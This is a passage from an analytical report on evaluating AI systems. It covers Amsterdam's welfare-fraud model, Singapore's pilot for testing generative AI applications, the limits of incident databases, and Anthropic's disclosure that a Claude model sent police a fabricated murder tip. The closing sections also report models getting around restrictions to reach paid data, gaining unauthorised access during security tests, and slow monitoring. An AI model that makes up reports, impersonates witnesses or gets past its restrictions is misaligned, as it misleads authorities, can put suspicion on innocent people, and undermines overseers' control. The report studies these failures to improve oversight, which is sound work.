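After stopping the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has postponed a promised report on that bias several times. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two directly. The city judged the model against an ideal of no bias, when the practical question was whether it would wrongly investigate fewer people than the caseworkers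 would.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, argued that a model can treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in one district, and that each smaller group is harder to check. He also objected to using past data to judge what citizens will do. No trial can settle that objection, because it concerns what a government should be allowed to do to people even if its model is accurate.

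The city's register still carries the evidence published before the pilot, even though the pilot's result is now known. The entry, last changed in September 2025, correctly marks Smart Check as out of use, but it still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process and as better than staff at spotting applications to investigate.

### Testing applications in Singapore

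Amsterdam built its own model, but most organisations buy one and connect it to their own data and software. Much work on AI testing concerns the models themselves, whereas the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports on an attempt to test the finished applications. The foundation belongs to Singapore's media and technology regulator, and from February 2025 it matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, in Singapore and eight other places.

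A finished application is harder to test than a model alone. It can fail at more points, because the model has to work with the organisation's data sources, processes and other systems. What counts as a failure also depends on how the application is used. A clinic can tolerate far fewer errors than a shop can from its customer service chatbot.

TechNode Global reports that participants in the pilot found it hard to decide which of the possible risks to test for in their situation, and that the organisers recommend involving subject experts throughout. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, the pilot found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. For example, software can run 10,000 CVs through a screening system overnight, but an experienced recruiter who knows which career gaps are harmless still has to judge which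 rejections were mistakes.

This makes good testing expensive, so organisations will be tempted to let another AI judge the results. That may be reasonable if they check a sample of its judgements against those of experts. If the judging AI shares the screener's biases, it will approve the rejections the test is meant to catch.

The pilot is a useful record of practical problems but weaker evidence that such tests prevent harm. The participants were willing to have their systems tested, and the organisers of a demonstration project have little reason to publish an embarrassing failure. To find out whether the tests predict the problems users meet, someone would have to follow the 17 applications for a year or two and compare those problems with the ones testers found. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) records that the scheme became permanent in July 2025. There will therefore be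 more cases to follow.

### What incident counts can show

Incident records can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026) describes in TIME as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, covers cases in which AI reportedly caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

A 55% increase in the number of incidents does not show that AI became more dangerous to use, because the count does not account for how much people used it. If people used AI 55% more in 2025, the rate of incidents would have stayed the same. The same problem affects comparisons between products. A CV screener with three known incidents in a million applications has a better record than one with a single incident in 50,000.

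The count also depends on what people notice and journalists report. A faked video of a president is likely to enter the database. The roughly 500 suitable women the employer's CV-screening AI rejects each year would probably never appear in it. If one of them sued and a newspaper covered the case, the database might gain one entry.

As in the company surveys, the count depends heavily on how an incident is defined. A separate OECD monitor counted 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than that in all of 2025. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that counts for past years also change as people add older cases. The newest year may therefore look better than it was.

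Individual entries are more useful than the totals. For example, the OECD monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes how AI models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. It gives a cause (wrongly configured test environments), lists the developer's response and explains why the event counts as an incident. Another organisation that tests AI could use the entry to check its own set-up straight away, but should then look for a fuller account because an AI wrote the summary.

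A single reliable report can also disprove a claim that something never happens. An empty incident record is much weaker evidence for such a claim, because perhaps nobody was looking for incidents.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published an account of unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites. The best-known case involved the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and sent the police a made-up tip, posing as someone who might have seen a person matching the description.

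Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions did not rule out sending forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In audit terms, this was a fault in the safeguard's design. The list covered the dangers its writers had foreseen, which did not include a false report to the police.

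In other cases in the disclosure, existing restrictions failed in operation. Some models got past them and reached data that websites charged for. Forbidding more actions would not have been enough to prevent these cases.

Detection was also slow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam and never reached an investigator, which Anthropic could not have counted on. A more convincing tip might have taken up detectives' time or directed suspicion at a real person.

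Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a stronger response than rewriting the instructions, because a model without internet access cannot send a form even if it ignores them. However, tests without real websites are less realistic, and developers use realistic tests to find such problems before customers do.

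Anthropic's disclosure is unusually good evidence in one respect, because it reports failures that embarrassed the company, but it is still the company's own account. The number of incidents means little without the number of test runs, and the monitoring took two months to reveal one case, so it may have missed others. An outsider could learn more if Anthropic let an independent team search a random sample of the logs, or plant harmless forbidden actions and measure how long the monitors took to raise an alarm.

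The CV employer could measure its own speed in the same way. At 8,000 rejections a year, a faulty update that went unnoticed for two months would affect about 1,300 people. Comparing pass rates every week would shorten the delay, although each weekly figure would rest on fewer than 200 applications and fluctuate by chance. The employer could set one threshold for investigating and a higher one for switching the AI off. It could also add each fault it finds to the test cases that the next version must pass.
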